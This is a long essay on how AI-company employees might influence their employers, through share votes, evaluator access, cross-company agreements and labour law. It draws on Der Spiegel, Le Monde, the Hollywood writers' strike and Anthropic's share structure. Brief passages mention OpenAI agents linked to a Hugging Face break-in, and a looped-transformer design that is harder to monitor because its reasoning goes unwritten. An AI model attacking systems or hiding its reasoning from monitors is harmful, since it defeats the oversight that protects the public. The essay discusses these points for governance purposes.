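GM could deny Saturn new models because GM owned it. Employees who own part of their company, or who can refuse a new owner, have some power over the owners. Staff at the German magazine *Der Spiegel* and the French newspaper *Le Monde* have had such power for decades. Many AI researchers also own shares, often worth millions of dollars, but these shares carry few votes and give the researchers a financial reason to want releases on time.

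### How shares carry votes

An ordinary share carries one vote, so employees' influence depends on how many shares they hold and whether they vote together. They can block some decisions with far less than half the votes. If a company's rules require 75% approval for a merger, holders of 26% (a "blocking minority", in legal terms) can stop it. A company can also create a special class of share with extra votes or a veto over certain decisions, or require approval from a group of staff for any buyer who would take control.

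Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, gave its employees shares with ten votes each when it went public in 2021. The Collective Intelligence Project expects such shares to eventually give employees majority control of the board. But Ginkgo's founders count as employees and held many of the ten-vote shares. The company also still laid off about a third of its staff in 2024.

Ordinary shares at least let employees raise a subject at the annual meeting. In 2019 Amazon employees used their shares to force a vote on a climate plan. The proposal lost with about 30% support, though Amazon announced a climate pledge a few months later. Founders who control the votes can ignore such pressure for longer. Meta resisted shareholder campaigns over children's safety for years before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders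 to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

### Der Spiegel

Rudolf Augstein, the publisher of *Der Spiegel*, gave half of the company to its employees in 1974. They hold it through a partnership that people can join after three years at the publishing house. Employees of the television subsidiary can't join. *Spiegel-Employees*, a profile of the partnership, reports more than 800 eligible voters. Every three years they elect representatives, who vote the whole stake as a block, which scattered shareholders rarely manage to do.

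The staff own a majority but can't run the company alone, because major decisions, including the choice of editor, need 76% of the votes. While Augstein lived, the staff had 50% and the publisher Gruner + Jahr had 25%, so even together they needed his support. *The Augstein family* explains that after he died in 2002, the two partners used a right in the company's articles to buy 1% from his heirs, which they split equally. According to *Der Spiegel*, a profile of the magazine, the staff now have 50.5%, the media group Bertelsmann has 25.5% through its purchase of Gruner + Jahr, and the family has 24%. The family lost its veto through the sale because the other two owners now have exactly 76% together, but the staff and Bertelsmann can each still veto major decisions.

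The staff have used their power mostly over editors. Columbia Journalism Review's *Shop Stewards* (2008) reports that in 2007 their representatives decided that Stefan Aust, who had edited the magazine for 13 years, should go. Circulation was good, but many journalists thought the magazine's quality had declined, and he wasn't easy to work for. The owners dismissed both his successors in 2013.

The next editor, Wolfgang Büchner, wanted joint heads for the print and online departments, so the print heads would have to reapply for their jobs. Most of the print newsroom signed a protest, and Büchner left at the end of 2014. The online journalists, who had more to gain from his plan, worked for a subsidiary and had no vote in the partnership at the time. A staff-owned AI company could have the same problem if its engineers held the votes but the contractors and outside evaluators who tested its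 models had none.

Ownership didn't protect the staff from cost cuts. In late 2015, as print advertising and sales fell, the company announced it would cut about 150 of its roughly 730 jobs. Employees who share in the profits lose money if the company spends too much, so they may accept cuts that a union would fight.

The partnership has lasted more than fifty years and outlived its founder, and it doesn't depend on journalists being scarce. Its main weakness as a model is that it began with the owner's gift of half the company.

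### Le Monde

Journalists at *Le Monde* held a large stake from 1951 and for decades were its most powerful shareholders. They lost control in 2010, when the indebted newspaper needed outside money and three businessmen, Pierre Bergé, Xavier Niel and Matthieu Pigasse, bought it.

When Le Monde was sold in 2010, France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence (2010), noted that the paper's internal shareholders would keep a blocking minority on certain decisions. Journalists, other staff and readers kept about a quarter of the shares through a group called the Independence Pole. Journalists also vote on each new director of the newspaper, who needs 60% support. In 2015 the owners' candidate, Jérôme Fenoglio, got only 55%, but he won a second vote a few weeks later.

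None of these rights covered a sale by the owners. In October 2018 Pigasse sold 49% of the company that held his stake to Daniel Kretinsky, a Czech energy billionaire. The journalists feared that Kretinsky would gradually take control and asked the owners for a right to approve any new controlling shareholder. In an open letter, part of which the Prague Business Journal published, they complained that the newspaper might, for the first time in its history, have to accept a new shareholder without consulting them.

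Public pressure from Le Monde's journalists meant that refusing to sign would damage the owners' reputations. On 10 September 2019, 460 of the journalists published their demand, and 500 public figures backed it three days later, according to Sardet (2019), in *Plateforme pour renforcer la protection du journalisme et la sécurité des journalistes*, a draft reply by the French government to the Council of Europe. Dawn's *Hundreds of writers want to see independence of iconic daily upheld* reports that the journalists gave Kretinsky until 17 September. Niel had already agreed. Kretinsky and Pigasse missed the deadline but signed soon afterwards, and by early October Columbia Journalism Review's *At Le Monde, journalists win a battle for editorial independence* (2019) reported a victory. The journalists didn't need scarce skills to win, because the newspaper's value depended on readers trusting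 it.

Kretinsky sold his shares to Niel in 2023 (Influencia, *Le milliardaire tchèque Daniel Kretinsky revend à Xavier Niel ses parts*, 2023). Niel then moved those shares and his own to a fund for press independence. The fund is now the largest shareholder in the newspaper's publisher, and its rules forbid it to sell its stake. This protects the staff better than their right of approval does, because the largest stake can't come up for sale. However, the fund's board now has much of the power the owners once had, so the staff need to watch who sits on it.

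A right to refuse a buyer is also limited by the need for somebody to own the shares. When an ordinary French company whose articles require approval of a buyer refuses one, it must have someone else buy the shares within three months, or the sale can go ahead. An AI company's staff would struggle to find another buyer for a stake worth $200 billion. They could use such a right to bargain for conditions, as *Le Monde*'s journalists did with their existing owners, but probably couldn't delay a determined seller for long.

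### What votes AI employees have

OpenAI's employees cannot elect directors, however many shares they own, because the nonprofit appoints the whole board. Shareholders may have some part in removing a director. When the company restructured in October 2025, staff and investors other than Microsoft together owned about 47% of it. OpenAI is not publicly listed, so it hasn't had to publish a prospectus explaining its employees' voting rights.

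According to Anthropic's prospectus, staff who own Class A shares, the kind the public can buy, have one vote per share. All the Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the vote, and the founders' single Class F share carries the other 50.1%, so the founders can outvote all other shareholders combined. If employees owned 15% of the Class A shares, they would have about 7.5% of the total vote.

The one exception would be a deadlock among the seven founders, which would be rare. They decide by majority how to vote their share, and if they can't reach one, it generally follows the split among Class A holders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The employees' 15% would then count as 15% of the whole.

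Anthropic's Class E shares give employees votes on "certain limited matters" but carry no economic rights, according to its *Form S-1* (2026). Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) repeats an earlier report that these votes would break ties on some corporate issues. According to the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares she has pledged to charity. An early engineer who has pledged 50,000 shares would therefore have about a hundred times the votes of a new tester who has pledged 500, even if the tester knows far more about the model under discussion.

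### Tender offers and listings

Before a company goes public, employees can usually sell shares only in tender offers, in which the company or its investors offer to buy them. The company decides who may sell and how much. In a 2025 offer, Anthropic let people with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors in October 2025. These sales can make employees freer to speak, because those who have sold shares can better afford to lose their jobs. They also give the company leverage over employees waiting for the next sale, as OpenAI's old exit agreements showed.

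A listing ends most of the company's control over employees' share sales. Once the restrictions on early sales expire, an Anthropic employee can sell on the Nasdaq without anyone's permission. But the votes go with the shares, so employees who sell to buy houses and diversify their savings gradually give up what little say they had. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) expected the listing to create thousands of millionaires on paper, and many of them will presumably want to sell shares for cash.

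A listing also lets staff see sooner how caution affects the value of their shares. If testers delay a model, staff at a private company may not learn the effect for months, whereas staff at a listed company find out the same day. OpenAI's staff may soon be in this position, because the company could list as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

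### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust that elects four of Anthropic's seven directors holds a single Class T share, which has no economic rights and no expiry date. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself. It would have to persuade the directors it elects to do so, or replace them with others who would.

Employees don't elect the trustees. Anthropic said in 2023 that sitting trustees would choose new ones. In October 2026 the trust had five seats, one of them empty. Lichtenberg lists the four trustees as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They have no shares in the company to protect, so they are more independent than the staff, but they probably know much less about how its models behave. Zvi thinks the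 trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Letting safety staff nominate someone for the empty seat, or brief the trustees without executives in the room, would be an easy improvement.

Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change its trust without the trustees' consent. Zvi reads the 2026 prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. That would give staff more influence than the phrase "limited matters" suggests. If the founders need employees' votes to overrule the trust, employees can protect it by withholding them. They could also help the founders overrule it if it blocked a profitable release, much as OpenAI's staff helped defeat their board in 2023.

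Employees will lose their special vote when the founders' control ends. Once too few founders remain in their holding company, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels both the Class F and Class E shares without payment, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust would keep its share. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any outsider trying to take over the board. Anthropic's detailed plan for its founders' departure therefore removes the employees' special vote just when new leaders take over.

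### Ten million dollars and a six-month delay

The most common objection to giving employee-shareholders more power is that their shares will make them reckless. Suppose a researcher owns $10 million in shares of a listed AI company. Testers want to delay a model by six months, and the news would lower the share price by 15%. That isn't an extreme fall, since Anthropic's share price dropped about 13% on its first day of trading, from $111.50 at the open to $97.17 at the close.

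If she plans to sell next month, the delay costs her $1.5 million. If she can't sell for two years, most of the fall in the share price may have reversed by then. Suppose the delay lowers the price by only 3% in the long run, because competitors gain some customers, and that releasing the model now carries a 10% chance of an accident within two years that would cut the price by 60%. Delaying reduces that chance to 2%.

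| | She sells next month | She holds for two years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the delay to her | $1.5 million | $300,000 |
| Expected loss from an accident that the delay avoids | Almost nothing | $480,000 |
| What her shares give her reason to prefer | Release now | Delay |

Long vesting, or a long ban on selling, can therefore make a shareholder more cautious if the delay reduces the risk enough. If the delay only reduced the chance of an accident to 6%, it would save her $240,000, and she would do better if the company released the model now. Anthropic's restrictions last up to 180 days for most holders, which is only about as long as the delay in this example.

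Even a patient shareholder has too little reason to worry about the worst accidents. If her shares are worth $10 million, she can lose at most that much, whether an accident does $2 trillion of damage or $20 trillion. Harm that nobody traces to the company doesn't affect the share price at all.

She may care about other things more than money, though. Suppose she shares Hubinger's fear that AI may kill everyone. If she believed the delay would reduce that risk by one percentage point, she would oppose the delay only if she valued everyone's survival, including her own, at less than $150 million.

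The evidence on how employees behave is mixed. The accounting researchers Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal studied American companies that had misreported their finances. These companies granted ordinary staff more stock options while the misreporting lasted, and those that granted more were less likely to face allegations from whistleblowers. The options may have kept staff quiet, but optimistic companies may also grant more options and have less suspicious staff. At OpenAI in 2023, the employees who demanded Altman's return "held valuable equity", as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* notes. A planned sale of their shares was at risk, but many also liked Altman and thought the board had behaved badly.

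In September 2026, some AI employees urged a pause even though Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to go public. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that companies needed to "slow down", according to The Irish Times. Coxon gave up his unvested shares. Equity doesn't silence everyone, then, but nobody knows how many of their colleagues kept quiet until they could sell.

A company could reduce the conflict by paying its safety testers in cash, or in shares they can't sell until several years after a release. Cash alone would leave them without votes, but Anthropic's Class E shares show that a company can issue voting shares that have no financial value. The company could give such shares to whoever works as a safety tester, let the testers elect a trustee or a director, and keep the shares in force after the founders leave.

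## Rival companies, governments and agreements across the industry

If Anthropic's safety testers had a vote and used it to delay a model, OpenAI could release its own model in the meantime. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each company can slow its own work but not anyone else's, so each moves faster than it thinks wise. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if neither does.

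### Two companies and a choice

The table shows two companies that can either test their next model thoroughly or release it early. The figures are invented profits in billions of dollars.

| | B tests thoroughly | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests thoroughly** | A earns 60, B earns 60 | A earns 20, B earns 80 |
| **A releases early** | A earns 80, B earns 20 | A earns 40, B earns 40 |

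A earns $20 billion more by releasing early, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release early and earn $40 billion each, although they would have earned $60 billion each if both had waited.

If A's staff win a veto and force thorough testing, A's profit falls from $40 billion to $20 billion and B's doubles. The world becomes slightly safer, because one company rushing is probably less dangerous than two. If the risk of a serious accident is 10% when both rush, 8% when one does and 2% when neither does, A's staff have given up $20 billion of their employer's profit to reduce the risk by only two percentage points.

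Staff at both companies could do much better together by promising to stop work if their own company releases early while its rival is still testing. If a stoppage costs a company $30 billion, releasing early against a careful rival earns it $50 billion instead of $80 billion, so it prefers to keep testing and earn $60 billion. Any stoppage that costs more than $20 billion would be enough to make testing the more profitable choice.

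The companies still need to trust each other, because the promise lapses if the rival releases early. If each company expects the other to cheat, both will rush as before. Employees can help because they are more likely than a rival's executives to notice their own company cheating. But they might have to reveal confidential information to warn the other company's staff, and their employer could fire them for it.

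A third company can also ruin the agreement. If it rushes and takes $25 billion from each of the two careful companies, they earn $35 billion each, which is less than the $40 billion they would get by rushing. An agreement therefore has to cover most of the serious competitors, which is why many AI employees have turned to governments.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web (2026), 1,134 people signed it on the first day, asking Washington for a way to slow AI. The programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324 signatures. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment (Fortune, 2026).

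In an open letter, frontier lab employees warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

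According to a count that thezvi reproduces, the signatories make up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on workforce sizes from LinkedIn. Senior people signed at much higher rates. Hardly anyone from xAI signed, which matters because one company determined to stay out can undermine an agreement.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Meta declined to comment, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The endorsements helped the campaign, but it is poor evidence of employee power, because staff were asking for something their chief executives also wanted and nobody threatened to stop work.

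Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that the statement's wording understated the danger. He is right that it was mild, though a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at another AI company, valued the statement because everyone learned from it that others saw the same need for coordination. He also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

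### Letting outsiders in

They made a start in September, when Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-level access to Anthropic and Altman promised "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The July statement's contribution is hard to judge, because Coxon's resignation and new details of the Hugging Face attack came in between. Later that month, leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House that committed them to external auditors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that this oversight is voluntary.

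Anthropic has come much closer to keeping its promise. In October it gave office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams to six employees of METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

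OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with METR and three other organisations. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, have published their terms in some detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to internal risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks |
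| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff, with OpenAI told before any substantive talk with others | Approved researchers |
| Limits on publishing | Narrow redactions, which METR can criticise publicly | Redactions, and nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Redactions, and nothing about models OpenAI uses only internally |

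Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards), and Goodfire will mostly help OpenAI's researchers understand what happens inside the models. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. OpenAI says that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

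For employees, the rules on contact with outside evaluators matter most. An Anthropic tester who thinks her manager has ignored a bad result can take it to METR as she would to a colleague. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that if an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before the two can talk properly. OpenAI says evaluators may ask to speak to other staff. After the October dismissals, few employees will want the company to know they approached an outsider. Korbak, one of the three people OpenAI fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise".

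Transluce can take disputes and its full, unredacted report to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. It is taking no payment from OpenAI. Anthropic, however, pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies already ran a joint business group.

METR's first results from Anthropic show both the value and the limits of better access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider could hardly have challenged the company on that without private data. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found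 most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Competition therefore limits what the public can learn even from the more open company.

Evaluators cannot stop a release, but they could help with the trust problem in the two-company example. METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. Although neither company has hired it to do so, it could in principle confirm to each that the other was keeping an agreement, without revealing the other's secrets.

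### When staff at rival companies refuse the same work

Alexander thinks staff at rival companies could make the agreement themselves. In his example, OpenAI's researchers refuse to build a looped transformer, a model that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. It is harder to monitor because it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Altman replies that Anthropic will build one first if they don't. The researchers then ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike if their company built one. If Anthropic's staff say yes, OpenAI has less reason to fear losing its lead.

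This is the two-company agreement from the table, with staff penalizing a company that breaks it. Alexander accepts that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the model, but he hopes governments could build on such a deal.

American antitrust law makes it hard for executives at rival AI companies to agree directly to delay new products. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to restrain trade by agreement, and a joint delay is an obvious example. Good intentions are a weak defence. A society of professional engineers once banned competitive bidding by its members, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society and refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. Companies may still set some technical safety standards together, but a shared six-month delay would be much riskier legally.

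Employees have more freedom because Congress has exempted ordinary union activity from antitrust law since 1914. Without that exemption, any strike for higher pay could be an illegal agreement not to compete. Courts later extended some protection to contracts between unions and employers. In general, a union keeps the exemption as long as it pursues its members' interests and doesn't work with businesses to control a market.

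In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), a New York electricians' union got local contractors to buy equipment only from manufacturers who employed its members, and got those manufacturers to sell only to contractors who also employed them. Outside manufacturers lost the city's market, prices rose, and the employers and the union shared the benefits. The Supreme Court held that the union could have pursued many of the same aims alone, but had no exemption from antitrust law once it took part in a business monopoly.

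*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) is closer to Alexander's example. A small coal company claimed that the miners' union had agreed with large companies to drive small ones out of business by demanding the same high wages from them, whether or not they could afford to pay. The Court said that a union may decide for itself to seek the same terms from every employer, but that it loses the exemption if it promises one group of employers that it will impose those terms on their competitors.

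OpenAI's staff could therefore decide on their own to refuse a design and encourage Anthropic's staff to do the same. If Altman told them he would drop the design provided they made sure Anthropic dropped it too, their agreement would closely resemble the one in *Pennington*. Alexander admits that his example may be borderline legal, and that much depends on whether it looks like a "nod-and-wink deal" between the chief executives. An executive who sympathises with the staff could help them by not getting involved.

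The subject of the demand matters too. In another 1965 case, *Local 189 v. Jewel Tea*, Chicago butchers won a contract that stopped food shops from selling fresh meat after 6 p.m. This restricted competition, but the Supreme Court upheld it because it was closely connected to the butchers' working hours. By analogy, unions at several AI companies could more safely demand two weeks to test every model than a ban on building looped transformers, because the first demand concerns testers' workload, even though it would also slow every company down.

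Alexander expects any penalties to be weak and thinks a court case might outlast the time left before human-level AI. A 1982 Supreme Court ruling gives him some support. American dockworkers had refused to handle Soviet cargo after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the Court held that a federal law limiting court orders in labour disputes applied even to this political protest. But in a separate case that year, the Court let an importer sue the union for its losses, because the boycott had hit a business with which the dockworkers had no dispute. Employees who refused to build their own AI company's model would have a better defence against such a claim. Under antitrust law, however, any business they illegally harmed could seek three times its losses, which would be frightening for an informal group without a union's lawyers or money.

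### The Hollywood writers' contract

The Writers Guild of America, a union for film and television writers, has already won limits on AI from competing companies in a single contract. It bargains with an alliance that represents Disney, Netflix and most of their rivals. When the guild asked for limits on AI in the spring of 2023, the alliance refused and offered annual meetings to discuss new technology. About 11,500 writers began a 148-day strike on 2 May.

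The contract they won has these main terms on AI:

- AI-written text does not count as a writer's work, so a studio cannot use it to take away a writer's credit or cut her fee.
- A studio must tell a writer if it gives her AI-generated material.
- A writer may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require her to use it.
- Each studio must meet the guild at least twice a year, if asked, to discuss how it uses AI.

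The guild could take a studio that broke these rules to arbitration, so a writer didn't have to bring a case against a company like Disney alone. Because the studios shared a contract, none could get ahead of its main rivals by making its writers use AI. The guild also forbids its members to write for companies that haven't signed its contract. AI companies' staff could copy this rule only if enough of them joined one union, since a company that stayed out could otherwise hire anyone willing to work there.

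The writers and studios could not agree on whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts, so the guild only reserved the right to argue that they may not. The contract was also less secure than a law, because it ran only until 1 May 2026 and the writers had to bargain over AI again within three years.

A contract to slow AI development would be harder to get. The guild had bargained with the studios for decades and asked mostly for things that affected its members' pay and credit. It didn't ask studios to make fewer films. Employees of AI companies have no such union, and their employers can refuse to bargain over releases. The Hollywood contract is a good model for rules on how AI companies may replace or monitor their staff, and perhaps for minimum testing time, but it is much less useful as a model for banning a dangerous design.

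### How governments can support employees

A government can solve the competition problem more directly by imposing the same rule on everyone. If every company in the table had to test thoroughly, A's staff could insist on proper tests without losing the lead to B. But the rule would bind only companies under that government's authority, so American employees would still hear the argument that China was catching up.

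Governments can also give employees someone outside the company to talk to. METR has proposed that companies allow evaluators to interview staff privately, and a law could give staff the right to do this without their employer's approval. For now, even government testing depends on the companies' cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes its agreements with the American and British testing bodies as voluntary. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, suggests that with only about five frontier companies to examine, a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a private one.

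Existing law offers some help with antitrust. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can also sponsor voluntary agreements between companies to address threats to national defence. Companies that follow the approved terms have a legal defence against antitrust claims. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" could reasonably ask for such an agreement. It would give employees no vote, but they could ask the government to include their representatives in the talks.

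### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The same act lets the president require companies to put defence orders first, and the government has other ways to pressure a company that refuses. Anthropic came under such pressure in early 2026, in the dispute that prompted employee letters at Google and OpenAI. The company already supplied the Pentagon under a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted to use its models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding domestic mass surveillance and weapons that kill without human oversight.

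Much of the argument was about data that the government can legally buy. In a leaked memo that Lovely quotes, Amodei told his staff that the Pentagon could buy records of Americans' movements and other private information, then use AI to build profiles of those Americans, including their loyalties. He wrote that near the end of the talks the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's existing terms if the company deleted one phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". This is Anthropic's account, but if it is accurate, the two sides disagreed about a real use of AI as well as a principle.

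Anthropic refused, and the government labelled it a supply-chain risk, which can stop military contractors from using a company's products in their Pentagon work. Lovely writes that the government had previously given this label only to companies tied to countries it considers adversaries. The label threatened far more of Anthropic's business than the contract was worth, and Anthropic went to court over it. Several rivals, including OpenAI and Google, meanwhile accepted the Pentagon's terms.

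A staff veto at Anthropic would not have helped, because management already agreed with the employees who wanted these limits. It would have exposed the staff to the same pressure, and colleagues worried about their jobs or shares might have voted to give in. Anthropic did get some protection from having a product the government needed, though this lasts only until a rival offers something as good. By May, according to Lovely, the hacking abilities of its Mythos model had made officials more dependent on the company than ever, and both sides were reportedly looking for a settlement.

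### Whether elected governments should prevail

There is a strong case for letting the government decide how the army uses AI, because voters can remove a president but nobody outside Anthropic can remove its engineers. If a few hundred employees of an AI company could decide which weapons the country may have, they would hold a power that democracies normally deny even to generals. Many AI employees accept the general point. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier", wrote that democratic processes, not individual companies, should decide the pace of AI progress.

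One reply is that refusing to help is different from deciding policy. An engineer who won't build a targeting system leaves the government free to hire someone else, and democracies usually let people turn down work they think is wrong. This reply is convincing for one engineer, or for one company with capable competitors, but it weakens as an agreement covers more of the industry. If staff at every frontier company refused the same work, as the February letter's signatories hoped their leaders would, the government would have no one else to hire and the refusal would amount to a veto. The agreements that best solve the competition problem are therefore the hardest to defend against the democratic objection.

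Officials can also argue that the law already sets the limits and that a supplier shouldn't add its own, but an act can be lawful simply because no legislature has considered it. Congress never voted on whether AI should profile millions of people from purchased data, because until recently nobody could do it at that scale. Employees who refuse such work until Congress has decided are leaving the decision to elected representatives rather than overruling them.

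Secrecy is another difficulty, because voters can't hold officials to account for a classified use of AI they never hear about. Employees may be the only people outside government who know of it. This is a good reason to let them report abuses to Congress or an inspector, but it doesn't give them a right to decide what happens next.

A law that Congress has passed after public debate deserves much more deference than a demand from a government purchasing department during contract talks. California, Congress and the president may also want different things from the same company, so staff who defy one may be helping another enforce its rules. A clear law that applies to every company should therefore override employees' objections, though they should keep the right to refuse to do the work themselves and to tell legislators what they know. Employees have much less reason to give way when an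 official threatens their employer for refusing a contract that no law requires it to sign.
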